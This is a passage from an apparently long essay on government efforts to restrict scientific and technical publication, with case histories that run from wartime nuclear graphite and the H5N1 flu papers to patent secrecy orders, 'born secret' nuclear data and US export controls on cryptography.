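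Weart argued that publishing the American figure could have corrected the Germans' mistake, and might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Park, Herzele and Koeth recalculated the measurements from the wartime reports in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024). They found that everyone had used a scattering value about a fifth too low, but that the German graphite was still unsuitable as a moderator after correcting it.

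| Material | Wartime figure (millibarns) | Corrected figure (millibarns) |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite, Germany | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| U.S. Graphite's DCC | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| Speer graphite | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| National Carbon's AGOT, used in the Chicago reactor | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Pure carbon | 3.0 (Fermi, 1940); 7.5 (Bothe, 1941) | 3.2 |

Bothe's result held for the graphite he could get but not for pure carbon. The Siemens bricks contained about seven atoms of boron per million, and boron absorbs neutrons strongly. Bothe missed it because much of the boron escapes when graphite burns, a process nobody fully understood until the 1950s. Wilhelm Hanle of Göttingen found the boron within a few months. An army review in February 1942 acknowledged the impurity but judged it practically impossible to make anything purer. Siemens had made its best graphite from American petroleum coke, but imports had stopped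 in January 1940, and steelmakers badly needed the coke Germany had.

American physicists had the same trouble with boron until they found an unusually clean petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. National Carbon turned it into reactor graphite under the highest wartime priority, using furnaces at about 3,000°C. The withheld figure wasn't much of a secret either, because Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist on the German side, had already predicted 3.0 millibarns on theoretical grounds. Park and colleagues think Anderson and Fermi got so close to the true value for carbon by mistake, since the commercial graphite they had probably used had an absorption cross-section of about 5.2 millibarns.

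A published measurement might have led Bothe to look for boron a little sooner, but Germany would still have lacked the coke it needed. The missing measurement therefore doesn't explain why Germany gave up on graphite. Weart also thought that British and Soviet physicists might have taken graphite more seriously if they had seen the figure, and he may be right about that.

### Flerov notices the silence

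In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov and a colleague discovered that uranium atoms occasionally split without being hit by a neutron. In 1942 Flerov searched foreign journals for work on fission and, according to the Linda Hall Library, noticed that British, American and German physicists had all stopped publishing on it two years earlier. He concluded that governments had made the work secret because they were trying to build a bomb. That April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

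Flerov's inference was correct, but it is hard to say how much his letter achieved. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it. Soviet spies had already obtained the 1941 British report concluding that a bomb was feasible. A review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books (1995) credits this intelligence, along with reports of German work, with making Stalin think seriously about restarting nuclear research. Holloway says in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that the British report reached Moscow in October 1941, but that Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, apparently suspected a trap. Stalin did not sign an order to study a uranium bomb until September 1942, and the project stayed small until Hiroshima.

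Soviet physicists may have learned more from one published paper than from the absence of others. In 1939 Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Birmingham, published a method for calculating critical mass, though he had wondered whether he should. Two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, used it to work out that a bomb might need only about 10 kilograms of uranium. They had not published that result when Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941 and their work stopped.

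### The NSA asks to read papers first

Inman could not appeal to a war. The NSA panel that advised him in the late 1970s thought that published cryptography had already done serious damage, and told him he could either do nothing, seek a law or ask for voluntary cooperation. He first sought a law similar to the Atomic Energy Act, but the bill was "dead on arrival", in the words of the NSA history that Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) quotes, because Congress and the Carter administration both wanted to loosen the Pentagon's controls. He then turned to asking researchers to cooperate voluntarily.

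Inman had gone to California to meet the researchers. He had been puzzled by their interest in encryption, since the only early buyers he knew of, apart from governments, were drug dealers. At Stanford he learned that they wanted to protect commercial computers, a problem the NSA had not yet noticed. Hellman had tried not to encroach on the agency's work and had asked which topics to avoid. Its staff would not tell him, so even a researcher willing to cooperate would have struggled to know what to keep quiet about.

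In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to find a compromise. Wallerstein (1982) describes its work in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*. The nine members included mathematicians and computer scientists chosen by their professional societies, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They considered but rejected requiring researchers to submit every cryptography paper to the agency. None of them had sought a security clearance, so they could not judge how much secrecy the agency needed, and they thought researchers would cooperate more readily if submission were voluntary.

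The group recommended a trial of prepublication review. The NSA would invite authors to send it a manuscript when they sent it to a journal. The agency would return it promptly and explain, as far as it could, any change, cut or delay it wanted. An author who disagreed could go to a five-member panel, two named by the NSA director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and publishers would be free to ignore the result or not to take part.

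George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, was the only member to dissent. The government had recently put a secrecy order on one of his inventions and then withdrawn it. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real ciphers. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that controls were needed.

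By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and it settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. That was a sizable number for cryptography, a small field that produced fewer than 100 papers a year and had a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another. But submission was voluntary, and the researchers most likely to resist a change were also the least likely to ask for a review. The ideas that had worried the agency most were already public. The inventors of RSA had offered a technical report to anyone who sent them a stamped envelope, and 7,000 people asked for one.

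The NSA wasn't satisfied either. The agency and the journal reviewed papers at the same time, so the NSA feared that a paper with a real breakthrough might get out. Hellman pointed out that researchers who could not publish a paper could still give a hundred talks about it.

The scheme ran for about a decade. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it then "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied, so this scheme did not end the way Davida had feared. Inman came to think he had overestimated the danger, because foreign governments adopted the new ciphers much more slowly than he had expected. Asked what he would do differently, he said he would have wanted to know how quickly researchers could make good encryption available.

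### Two flu papers

The flu researchers had finished their experiments and submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature* before the US government asked them to hold anything back. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a committee of outside experts, read both manuscripts in the autumn of 2011. The board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general finding, that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. It called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences. In December, the Department of Health and Human Services passed it on as a request, which neither the researchers nor the journals had to accept. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the official statements that followed the board's review.

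The journals postponed publication. On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a 60-day moratorium on experiments meant to make dangerous bird flu viruses spread more easily between mammals, and on any work with H5N1 strains that already spread between ferrets. Stopping experiments went beyond what the government had asked for, but it did not affect the findings already in the two manuscripts. US agencies that did or paid for such research said they would also observe the moratorium, which eventually lasted about a year.

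Redaction depended on getting the missing details to the people who needed them, such as laboratories watching for dangerous mutations in countries with infected birds. In February the World Health Organization brought 22 people to Geneva to discuss this, including the researchers and representatives of affected countries. They read the full and shortened versions under tight security and concluded that redaction would not work. Nobody had a practical way to choose the recipients, reach them in many countries and keep the details confidential. The methods were also standard, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. The participants had more reason than most to want the data, but the White House ran into the same difficulty. According to CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012), the president's science adviser, John Holdren, told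 a congressman that legal and procedural hurdles had kept officials from setting up a system for sharing the details in time.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. It also heard new unpublished data on the virus's spread in nature and received a classified security briefing. This time it voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications.

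Members disagreed mainly about what Fouchier had made. The majority concluded from the revised paper that the mutations had not produced a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They said that information enabling anyone to build such a virus should still not be published. The six dissenters thought the altered viruses seemed as harmful as the original strain, and that the paper would help someone misuse the work in the near term. All the members found Kawaoka's paper acceptable, partly because he had used less virulent strains.

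They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority expected the mutations to help health agencies watch for dangerous strains, and feared that withholding them would damage cooperation with the countries where the virus was circulating. The minority replied that wild viruses might evolve differently, and that existing surveillance could not spot a highly transmissible strain before it spread. I think the minority had the stronger argument for the short term, but delay would have done little to improve surveillance either. The government accepted the majority's advice on 20 April. Fouchier had waited for the board, but at first said he would not apply for the export licence that Dutch officials thought he needed.

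### Why silence held in 1940

Many of the physicists who failed to agree on secrecy in April 1939 were withholding their results by the summer of 1940. The war had given American physicists a clear enemy and had already stopped the French and British from publishing, so physicists in New York no longer had to worry that a friendly rival would publish first. It is hard to tell which change mattered more because they came together, but Joliot-Curie's paper had been the immediate reason for abandoning secrecy in 1939. The number of laboratories had not fallen, and Szilard's first plan had protected credit much as Breit's did, so neither factor explains the shift.

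Breit and the NSA benefited from working with small fields, since a handful of people can read everything that a few dozen researchers write. But small numbers were not enough by themselves. Only two laboratories wrote the disputed flu papers, which were still published because the methods were familiar and the people who needed the details were scattered around the world. There was also no agreed enemy, since the board worried about an unnamed person or government misusing the results, while health agencies worried more about the virus in wild birds.

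Credit mattered most to researchers who were still building their careers. Breit could offer them a recorded submission date and eventual publication, so they lost little of lasting value by waiting a few years. Under redaction, the flu researchers would have kept credit for their main finding, but other scientists could not have checked or built on it. Cryptographers usually lost nothing by submitting a paper for review, which is probably why the scheme lasted as long as it did and why it restrained so little.

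## Ordering inventions and information secret

The NSA's prepublication review was voluntary, but two American laws bind researchers even if they have never held a security clearance or taken government money. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to anything that someone tries to patent in the United States. The Atomic Energy Act applies to certain nuclear information, regardless of who produces it or whether anyone wants a patent. Ordinary classification is much narrower. President Carter's 1978 executive order barred officials from classifying the results of independent private research unless the government first acquired a proprietary interest in them, though it did not change the Invention Secrecy Act.

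### How an application becomes a secret

A patent gives an inventor exclusive use of an invention for some years in return for a description from which a skilled person could make it. The military worries about this description. In 1950 a Navy lawyer told Congress about a copper-based paint that let warships stay at sea for 18 months with almost no loss of speed. He said he could hand anyone a barrel of the paint and they could not analyse and copy it in a reasonable time, but a patent application for it would be "a book which tells the complete story". The example comes from the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a long and mostly hostile investigation of the system.

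Congress first allowed patent secrecy in 1917, for wartime only, and in 1940 dropped the requirement that the country be at war. The 1951 Act extended the power into peacetime. The Act was meant to make officials review each order every year, but President Truman had declared a national emergency in December 1950, and orders could run without review until six months after the emergency ended. The emergency formally lasted until September 1978. When the committee investigated, one application filed in 1933 had been secret since 1947.

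Patent Office staff first compare every application with lists of sensitive subjects that the defence agencies supply. The current lists are secret, but a 1971 list that the government has released includes inflatable boats and solar generators as well as chemical weapons, according to Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*. In the 1979 fiscal year the office received 107,409 applications and showed 4,829 of them to defence agencies, which asked for 243 secrecy orders. Of those, 200 were for applications that arrived with security markings, usually because they came from the government or its contractors. The other 43 orders covered about one in every 2,500 applications received.

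The agency that reviews a private application decides whether disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security". If the agency's head thinks it would, the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order. The office can do little more than try to dissuade the agency by pointing out that the invention has already been published. The committee found that agency heads had delegated the decision to much lower-ranking officials. The government in effect has six months to act, since an applicant who has heard nothing by then may file abroad.

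The USPTO notice *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2025) lists three kinds of secrecy order. The mildest is meant only to prevent unlawful exports and otherwise allows the widest use of the invention. Another requires the applicant to handle classified material in the application like any other classified material. A general order covers cases that fit neither. Each order lasts a year, and the agency can renew it annually for as long as it decides the national interest requires it.

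### Penalties, appeals and compensation

Anyone who knows about an order and deliberately discloses the invention without permission faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both. The Patent Office may also treat the invention as abandoned, in which case the inventor loses any claim to compensation, according to Sierra IP Law's guide, *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*. The order covers the application's subject matter, so it stays in force even if the inventor withdraws the application.

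An inventor can petition the Patent Office to lift a secrecy order, but the office forwards the petition to the defence agency for a decision. The office expects about five such petitions a year. If the petition is denied, the inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Three appeals reached the Secretary between 1958 and 1980, and each time the government lifted the order before the Secretary ruled.

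Under the Act, inventors can claim compensation for the damage a secrecy order does and for any use the government makes of the invention. They can apply once the Patent Office finds the invention patentable. If the inventor and the agency can't agree, the agency may pay up to 75 per cent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. Inventors filed 29 claims with the Defense Department between 1945 and 1980. The armed services' patent board had requested over 41,000 orders since 1940. The department rejected ten of the claims and settled eight, five of them after the inventor sued.

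Inventors struggle to prove what an invention would have earned when a secrecy order forbids them to show it to customers. One inventor, Constant, told a court that he had lost financing, licences and demonstrations because of his order. The court agreed that such losses could be compensated, but after a trial he received nothing because his evidence was too speculative. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic settled with the Air Force for $63,000 in 2015, according to *Invention Secrecy*, a collection of records from the Federation of American Scientists.

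David Pelton Moore's case gives some idea of the losses. He had interested the United Mine Workers in paying to produce his rubber-based explosive, and he filed for a patent in 1955 while that deal was pending. The government imposed a secrecy order in March 1956 that lasted just over a year, and the union lost interest. Moore was 102 when the committee published its report, and he still didn't know which agency had asked for the order.

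### How many orders there are

The latest count is 6,543 orders in force, according to the patent attorney Hansen (2026) in *Your patent sucks*. Hansen also reports 18 new orders on private inventors, which officials call "John Doe" orders, in fiscal 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists the Patent Office's figures for the previous five years.

| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New orders | New orders on private inventors |
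|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 |

Private inventors received 76 of the 674 new orders in those five years, or about 11 per cent. The Navy and Air Force requested 281 of the 356 orders in 2024, so military work accounts for most of that year's jump. These counts don't show how many of the 6,543 orders now in force bind private inventors. Probably only a small minority do, but an order can stay in force for decades, so the annual figures are a poor guide to the total.

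### Davida and Nicolai

George Davida had personal reasons for dissenting from the voluntary review scheme. He had invented a cipher device to protect computers from intruders, and a foundation attached to the University of Wisconsin applied for a patent on it in October 1977. On 21 April 1978, Davida, one of his graduate students and the foundation received a secrecy order by post, issued at the NSA's request. The order allowed Davida to discuss his invention only with federal agents. It included no reason, duration or instructions for appealing.

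Davida's chancellor asked for help from the National Science Foundation, which had paid for the research. Before it could reply, the *Milwaukee Sentinel* printed the story and *The New York Times* picked it up. On 15 June, after 55 days, he got a one-paragraph notice lifting the order. Inman called the order a bureaucratic error. Middle managers had decided to request it, and the agency had no system for challenging them. After the press coverage, Inman had a committee of more senior officials review such requests. The committee found that Davida's material was already in the open literature.

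Inman made the other decision himself. Carl Nicolai and his colleagues in Seattle had designed an inexpensive scrambler for radio conversations and planned to sell it. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021) quotes the NSA's internal account of what happened in April 1978. The agency's research staff and the people who protected American communications both opposed a secrecy order. Howard Rosenblum, one of the opponents, pointed out that the device used spread spectrum, a technique that scatters a signal over a wide band of radio frequencies. He said so many unclassified systems already used the technique that it was too late to restrict it. The operations staff thought the invention was dangerous and wanted the order.

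Inman chose to "err on the side of national security". The inventors protested, newspapers covered their case alongside Davida's, and the government lifted the order in October, as Wallerstein records. That was about six months after the NSA's review. The protests probably mattered more than any new technical finding, since Rosenblum had made the best argument against the order before it went out.

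### An order on three Israelis

In 1986 Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir of the Weizmann Institute in Israel found a way for people to prove who they are without giving away the secret that proves it. Shamir was one of the inventors of RSA. Landau, in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense*, sets out the mathematics and what followed. In a simplified version, a shop's terminal checks a customer's card using small numbers:

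1. Everyone uses the same published number, here 55. The card holds a secret number, 9. Its owner squares it to get 81, divides by 55 and publishes the remainder, 26.
2. The card picks a random number, say 12, squares it to get 144, and sends the remainder, 34.
3. The terminal tosses a coin. On heads it asks for the random number, and checks that 12 squared leaves 34.
4. On tails it asks for the random number multiplied by the secret. That is 108, which leaves 53. The terminal checks that 53² leaves the same remainder as 34 × 26. Both leave 4.

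A cheat who doesn't know the secret can prepare for heads or tails but not both, and so passes a round half the time. The chance of passing 20 rounds, each with a new random number, is about one in a million. The secret stays hidden from the terminal because each round reveals only one of the random number and the product. With realistically large numbers, working backwards, as from 26 to 9 in this example, would be as hard as factoring.

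The three applied for a US patent on 9 July 1986. Their application mentioned "potential military applications", so the Patent Office had to send it to all the defence agencies. On 6 January 1987, three days before the six months ran out, the office imposed a secrecy order at the Army's request. The order required the three to warn every American they had told about the research and to report every foreigner they had told. By then the three had lectured on the research in Israel, Europe and the United States, including at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Berkeley.

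Shamir wrote to the organisers of a New York conference to which the group had submitted a paper, telling them they had to destroy their copies. The organisers told colleagues, some of whom telephoned the NSA, as did a *New York Times* reporter. The government rescinded the order within two days, though Shamir heard officially only six weeks later. The official reason was that the inventors were not US citizens. Defense Department spokesmen said the Army would not have asked for the order if it had known about their citizenship or known that the work was already public. The NSA would not comment, but Shamir publicly thanked "the NSA guys" for their help. The agency knew the field well enough to see that the order was pointless, and it wanted to protect its voluntary arrangement with cryptographers.

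### Born secret

Nuclear information can become secret without anyone issuing an order. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, and the Act of 1954, which opened nuclear power to private companies, kept it. It covers all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing the nuclear material that goes into them, and using that material to generate energy, except data the government has declassified. Such information counts as classified from the moment it exists, so lawyers call it "born secret".

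The law on Restricted Data applies whether the information comes from a weapons laboratory or a student, as Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?*, a paper on whether the law could cover the output of AI models. Passing Restricted Data on is a crime if the person means to injure the United States or has reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop anyone who is about to break the law. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources, and according to Zhang and Henderson the government classified his work. Officials also once classified a lecture by a Soviet citizen.

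The government tested its authority in court in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees, worked out the principle of the hydrogen bomb, and written an article about it for a magazine called *The Progressive*. The department sued to stop publication. It accepted that the science in the article was publicly available, but argued that the article was dangerous because it explained certain concepts that nobody had yet disclosed together. Judge Robert Warren, with some misgivings, granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that holds until a court can decide the case. He seems to have assumed that, because the government had shown the article could injure the country, the magazine had reason to believe it would.

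The government dropped the case after another, less expert account of how hydrogen bombs work appeared in print, so the court never reached a final decision. No appeals court ruled on whether Congress could make private people's ideas secret from the moment they were conceived, and Warren's decision does not bind other judges. Critics suspect that the government gave up because it expected to lose on appeal. That may be true, but the government also had much less secret information left to protect once the other account was published.

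The case was a poor test of private invention because Morland had arrived at information that the government had produced and classified long before, as the Federation of American Scientists points out. SILEX, by contrast, is a privately developed laser process for enriching uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235. Enrichment can lead to either reactor fuel or a bomb. The Department of Energy classified SILEX under the Atomic Energy Act. The federation first called this a unique case, then corrected itself after the head of the department's classification office recalled another laser process and a former head mentioned fusion work by the company KMS Fusion in the early 1970s.

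### The constitutional argument

The government argues that some technical descriptions are close to instructions for a hostile state, and that punishing someone after disclosure cannot undo it. Inman made a further argument about patents when discussing Davida. He said that a person who applies for a patent is asking the state for a commercial privilege and does not intend to share the idea except for profit. The House committee thought that went too far, and cited a tyre company that wanted to patent a way of destroying toxic chemicals in order to give it away. Even where profit is the motive, a secrecy order goes well beyond withholding the privilege, because it also stops the inventor from discussing the invention.

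This makes a patent secrecy order hard to distinguish from prior restraint. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War because the government had not justified the restraint. The government can impose a secrecy order without justifying it to a judge. The law requires only an agency head's opinion, which the committee noted was a looser test than officials had to meet to classify their own documents. The prior restraint objection therefore seems stronger against patent secrecy than against the injunction in the *Progressive* case, where the government had to persuade a court first.

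The Act has survived for more than seventy years, but Nestor finds that constitutional challenges to it are still very rare. By 1980, no court had reviewed whether any secrecy order was appropriate or tested the Act against the First Amendment. This is partly because the government tends to lift an order once someone fights it, as it did for Davida, Nicolai and Shamir. An inventor who is free to speak again may no longer have standing, the legal right to bring the case. Nestor proposes preserving that right after an order ends, so that a court could decide whether the Act is constitutional.

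### People who never file

Inman conceded that if Davida had published in academic journals instead of seeking a patent, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order". Diffie and Hellman had published a much more important idea in 1976, before any secrecy order could apply to it. A company can also keep an invention as a trade secret and never describe it to the Patent Office. The Act therefore works best on contractors, who already know their work is sensitive, and worst on outsiders who care more about publishing than about owning a patent.

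American law lets inventors apply for a patent up to a year after publishing, and Nestor argues that a reform that took effect in 2013 widened such exceptions, particularly for disclosures abroad. Someone can therefore present an invention at a conference, apply months later, and receive an order to conceal what the audience already knows. A cooperative inventor may do this unknowingly, because the application form mentions secrecy orders but neither the form nor the regulation it cites explains what might count as a threat to national security.

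Restricted Data rules cover people who never apply for anything, but officials still have to find them. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission published a notice telling "any person" working on isotope separation, the technology behind enrichment, to report as soon as they had demonstrated a process, so that the commission could advise them on classification. Researchers therefore had to know about the notice and come forward. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, the classification head who corrected the record on SILEX, said the government also had a long history of approaching private researchers itself.

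## Treating publication as an export

Export law applies whether or not anyone files for a patent, so it can cover an academic who only wants to publish. Congress wrote the Arms Export Control Act of 1976 with weapons in mind. The Act authorises the President to control exports of "defense articles and defense services" and to decide what belongs in those categories. The State Department keeps the Munitions List of these items, and anyone who knowingly exports one without a licence commits a crime. The list included ciphers as well as missiles and tanks.

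### From weapons to words

A ban on exporting a weapon achieves little if the manufacturer can send the drawings abroad instead. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) therefore also covered "technical data", meaning information about how to design, make or use a listed item, even if it was unclassified. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981) describes what was perhaps the most common case, a contract under which an American firm advises a foreign arms maker.

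Sending technical data abroad counted as an export, and describing it to a foreigner within the United States could count as one too. Lawyers call the second case a *deemed export*. According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), officials applied the restriction to open scientific meetings in the United States because a foreigner in the audience might take the information home.

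In 1980 the State Department proposed that a disclosure inside the United States would usually count as an export only if the speaker knew, or had reason to know, that the information would go abroad. A 1984 draft dropped that condition and relied on exemptions. One let a university share unclassified data with a foreign employee who worked there full time, lived permanently in the country and did not come from a prohibited country. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Revised Proposed International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1984) noted that this exemption did not cover students, part-time staff, seminar visitors or friends. Americans who knew the same data could travel abroad without a licence, as long as they did not disclose it to any foreigner.

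Both drafts exempted information that anyone could already buy at a newsstand or read in a public library. The exemption did not help anyone publishing a new paper, because its contents were not public until it was published.

### A letter to the engineers

Joseph Meyer, the NSA employee who wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) in July 1977, based his warning on these rules. The IEEE had published Hellman's papers. As Corrigan-Gibbs recounts, Meyer complained that IEEE groups had been "publishing and exporting" articles on encryption, a field that the arms regulations covered. He listed the issues that contained Hellman's work, without naming Hellman, and suggested that the authors and the IEEE might face prosecution. He wrote the letter on Inman's first day as director of the NSA and gave only his home address.

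Hellman and two of his students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to present new work on 10 October at an IEEE symposium at Cornell University. Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, whether they could go ahead. In his memo, Hellman acknowledged that secrecy about ciphers had served the Allies well in the Second World War, but argued that businesses now kept their records on computers and that weak commercial ciphers were themselves a threat to national security.

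Schwartz had ruled out the classification order and the Atomic Energy Act, which left the arms export law. Read broadly, that law could count a public talk about a cipher as exporting arms, though it was unclear whether a prosecution would survive a First Amendment challenge. He concluded that the group could legally publish, but noted that "at least one contrary view" existed, namely Meyer's. Hellman later recalled being told less formally that Stanford would defend him if the government prosecuted, but that if he lost, the university could not pay his fine or go to jail for him.

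Three days before the symposium, Schwartz advised against letting the students speak, because they were not Stanford employees and the university might struggle to justify paying their legal bills. Merkle and Pohlig at first wanted to give their papers anyway, but after talking to their families they agreed to stand on stage while Hellman presented for them, and the government took no action.

Meyer's letter changed who spoke at Cornell but not what the audience heard. But a weak legal threat had persuaded two graduate students not to present their own work, even though they had the support of a university and a tenured professor. A researcher without that support would have had more reason to give way.

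### The government's own lawyers object

Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, asked the Justice Department whether the arms regulations could lawfully restrict private cryptographers. In a memorandum of 11 May 1978, Assistant Attorney General John Harmon answered that the licensing system was a prior restraint and, as it stood, unconstitutional. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography* summarises the problem as a requirement, "without meaningful safeguards", to obtain a licence before publishing ideas.

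Harmon thought the State Department might be able to keep the licensing requirement if it set precise standards for granting or refusing licences, so that officials could not decide arbitrarily. The government would also have to go to court promptly to justify any refusal to license cryptographic information.

The State Department's 1980 proposal tried to narrow the range of people who needed a licence, but did not include the court review. In a 1981 opinion on the proposal, the Justice Department concluded that the government could require a licence from a firm that had agreed to help a foreign company acquire or use technology, much as it can punish someone who agrees to supply information for a bank robbery. It could also require a licence to use technical data to promote arms sales, because advertising has weaker constitutional protection. It could not ordinarily require one from a speaker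 who had no connection with any foreign enterprise and merely had reason to believe that a listener might use the information abroad.

The first of those conclusions came from the case of Edler Industries, an American aerospace firm that had agreed to help a French company with a technique for wrapping tape. The State Department refused a licence, Edler went ahead, and a court convicted it. In 1978 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, ordered a new trial. The judges accepted that the government could license such help. But they held that the information had to relate significantly and directly to a particular item on the Munitions List, and that if it also had peaceful uses, the exporter had to know or have reason to know that the customer intended the prohibited use.

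That test works for a contract because the exporter knows who the customer is and can ask what the technology is for. A journal article has thousands of readers, and its author doesn't know what most of them intend.

The U.S. Department of Justice found the State Department's 1984 draft better but still unconstitutional in some of its possible applications. In 1981, Justice Department lawyers had given two examples, a university lecturer and an engineer discussing theory with foreign friends at home, and the new exemptions did not fully protect either. The State Department had now received much the same objection three times in six years. It could keep an unclear rule with little difficulty, and as long as nobody challenged it in court, the rule could discourage people whom the government did not intend to prosecute.

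### Zimmermann's program and Karn's disk

In June 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American software engineer, released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email. It picked a random key for each message, encrypted the text with a fast cipher, and used public-key cryptography to send the key to the recipient. In a sworn statement for another programmer's lawsuit, Zimmermann said that he had published PGP domestically and that it had then "spread organically all over the world". PGP became the standard way to encrypt email. The US Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for three years.

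Somebody had posted PGP to Usenet, a network of discussion groups, where foreigners could copy it as easily as Americans could. This made the case harder than if Zimmermann had mailed a disk abroad. He maintained throughout that he had not put PGP on the internet himself, according to the IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). Meanwhile, he campaigned against the rules, telling a House subcommittee that the United States needed to change its export policy for cryptographic software (Zimmermann, *Testimony of Philip Zimmermann*, 1993).

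On 11 January 1996 the prosecutors dropped the case. Zimmermann's lawyer, Dubois, published their letter, which gave no reason. The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped* reports that William Keane, the prosecutor, would not explain the decision but stressed that the law had not changed. The investigation had not contained PGP, which was by then available worldwide. It may have deterred other programmers, and Keane's remark suggests that he hoped it would. The investigation also left open whether posting software on an American computer amounted to exporting it.

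Philip Karn, an engineer, tested the rules in early 1994 by asking the State Department whether he needed a licence to export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook that included printed source code (the human-readable text of a program) for several ciphers. The department replied that the book was in the public domain and outside the arms export rules. Karn then asked about a disk that contained only the source code from the book. The department ruled in *Request for Commodity Jurisdiction Determination* (1994) that the disk was a defense article and needed a licence.

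The U.S. Department of State restricted the disk because it feared that strong encryption would spread overseas, and someone with the disk could turn its files into a working program with little effort. But a foreign buyer of the book could type in or scan the code and get the same program, so the rule delayed a determined foreign government by a few days at most.

### What a key length means

Officials decided which encryption products to control largely by key length. A key is a string of bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so every extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. An attacker who finds no flaw in the cipher can still try every key until one turns the message into readable text. RSA needs much longer keys than ordinary ciphers because an attacker can break it by factoring, which is far quicker than trying every key.

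In the mid-1990s, most products with keys longer than 40 bits stayed on the Munitions List. The federal Data Encryption Standard (DES) of 1977, which banks used widely, had a 56-bit key. The National Research Council records that IBM's original version had a 128-bit key. According to an internal NSA history that Corrigan-Gibbs cites, the agency later tried to get IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two settled on 56.

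In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, showed that a machine built for less than $250,000 could break DES, which uses 56-bit keys. The machine's more than 1,800 custom chips together tested about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed, trying all 2⁵⁶ keys, or about 7.2 × 10¹⁶, would take a little over nine days. The machine found the key to a test message in 56 hours after trying about a quarter of them, whereas an attacker has to try half on average.

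| Key length | Number of keys | Time for the 1998 machine to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 12 seconds |
| 48 bits | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 52 minutes |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9.3 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

A billion such machines working together would still need 120 billion years to try every possible 128-bit key, the kind PGP had used since 1992.

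Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the NSA had wanted ciphers strong enough to protect people and companies from their competitors but not from a country that made a dedicated effort. A limit on key length achieves this only while governments have much faster computers than everyone else. By 1998 a charity could read 40-bit messages in seconds, so a foreign customer who bought a 40-bit American product had little protection from anyone. As part of its attempts to supply official ciphers, the government had offered to let companies export products with keys of up to 64 bits if a third party held a copy of each key. In September 1998, two months after the EFF's demonstration, the White House announced that it would relax controls on 56-bit products.

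### Bernstein and the four pages of code

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, had noticed that the arms rules controlled programs that encrypted messages but not one-way hash functions, which scramble any input into a number that nobody can practically work backwards from. He thought this was absurd, because anyone could turn a hash function into an encryption program, and he wrote Snuffle to prove it. Roughly, two people share a secret key, and each feeds the key and the message so far into the same hash function. If the function produces 17 and the next letter is H, the eighth in the alphabet, the sender adds 17 to 8 and transmits 25. The recipient's hash function also produces 17, and subtracting that from 25 gives 8, which is H.

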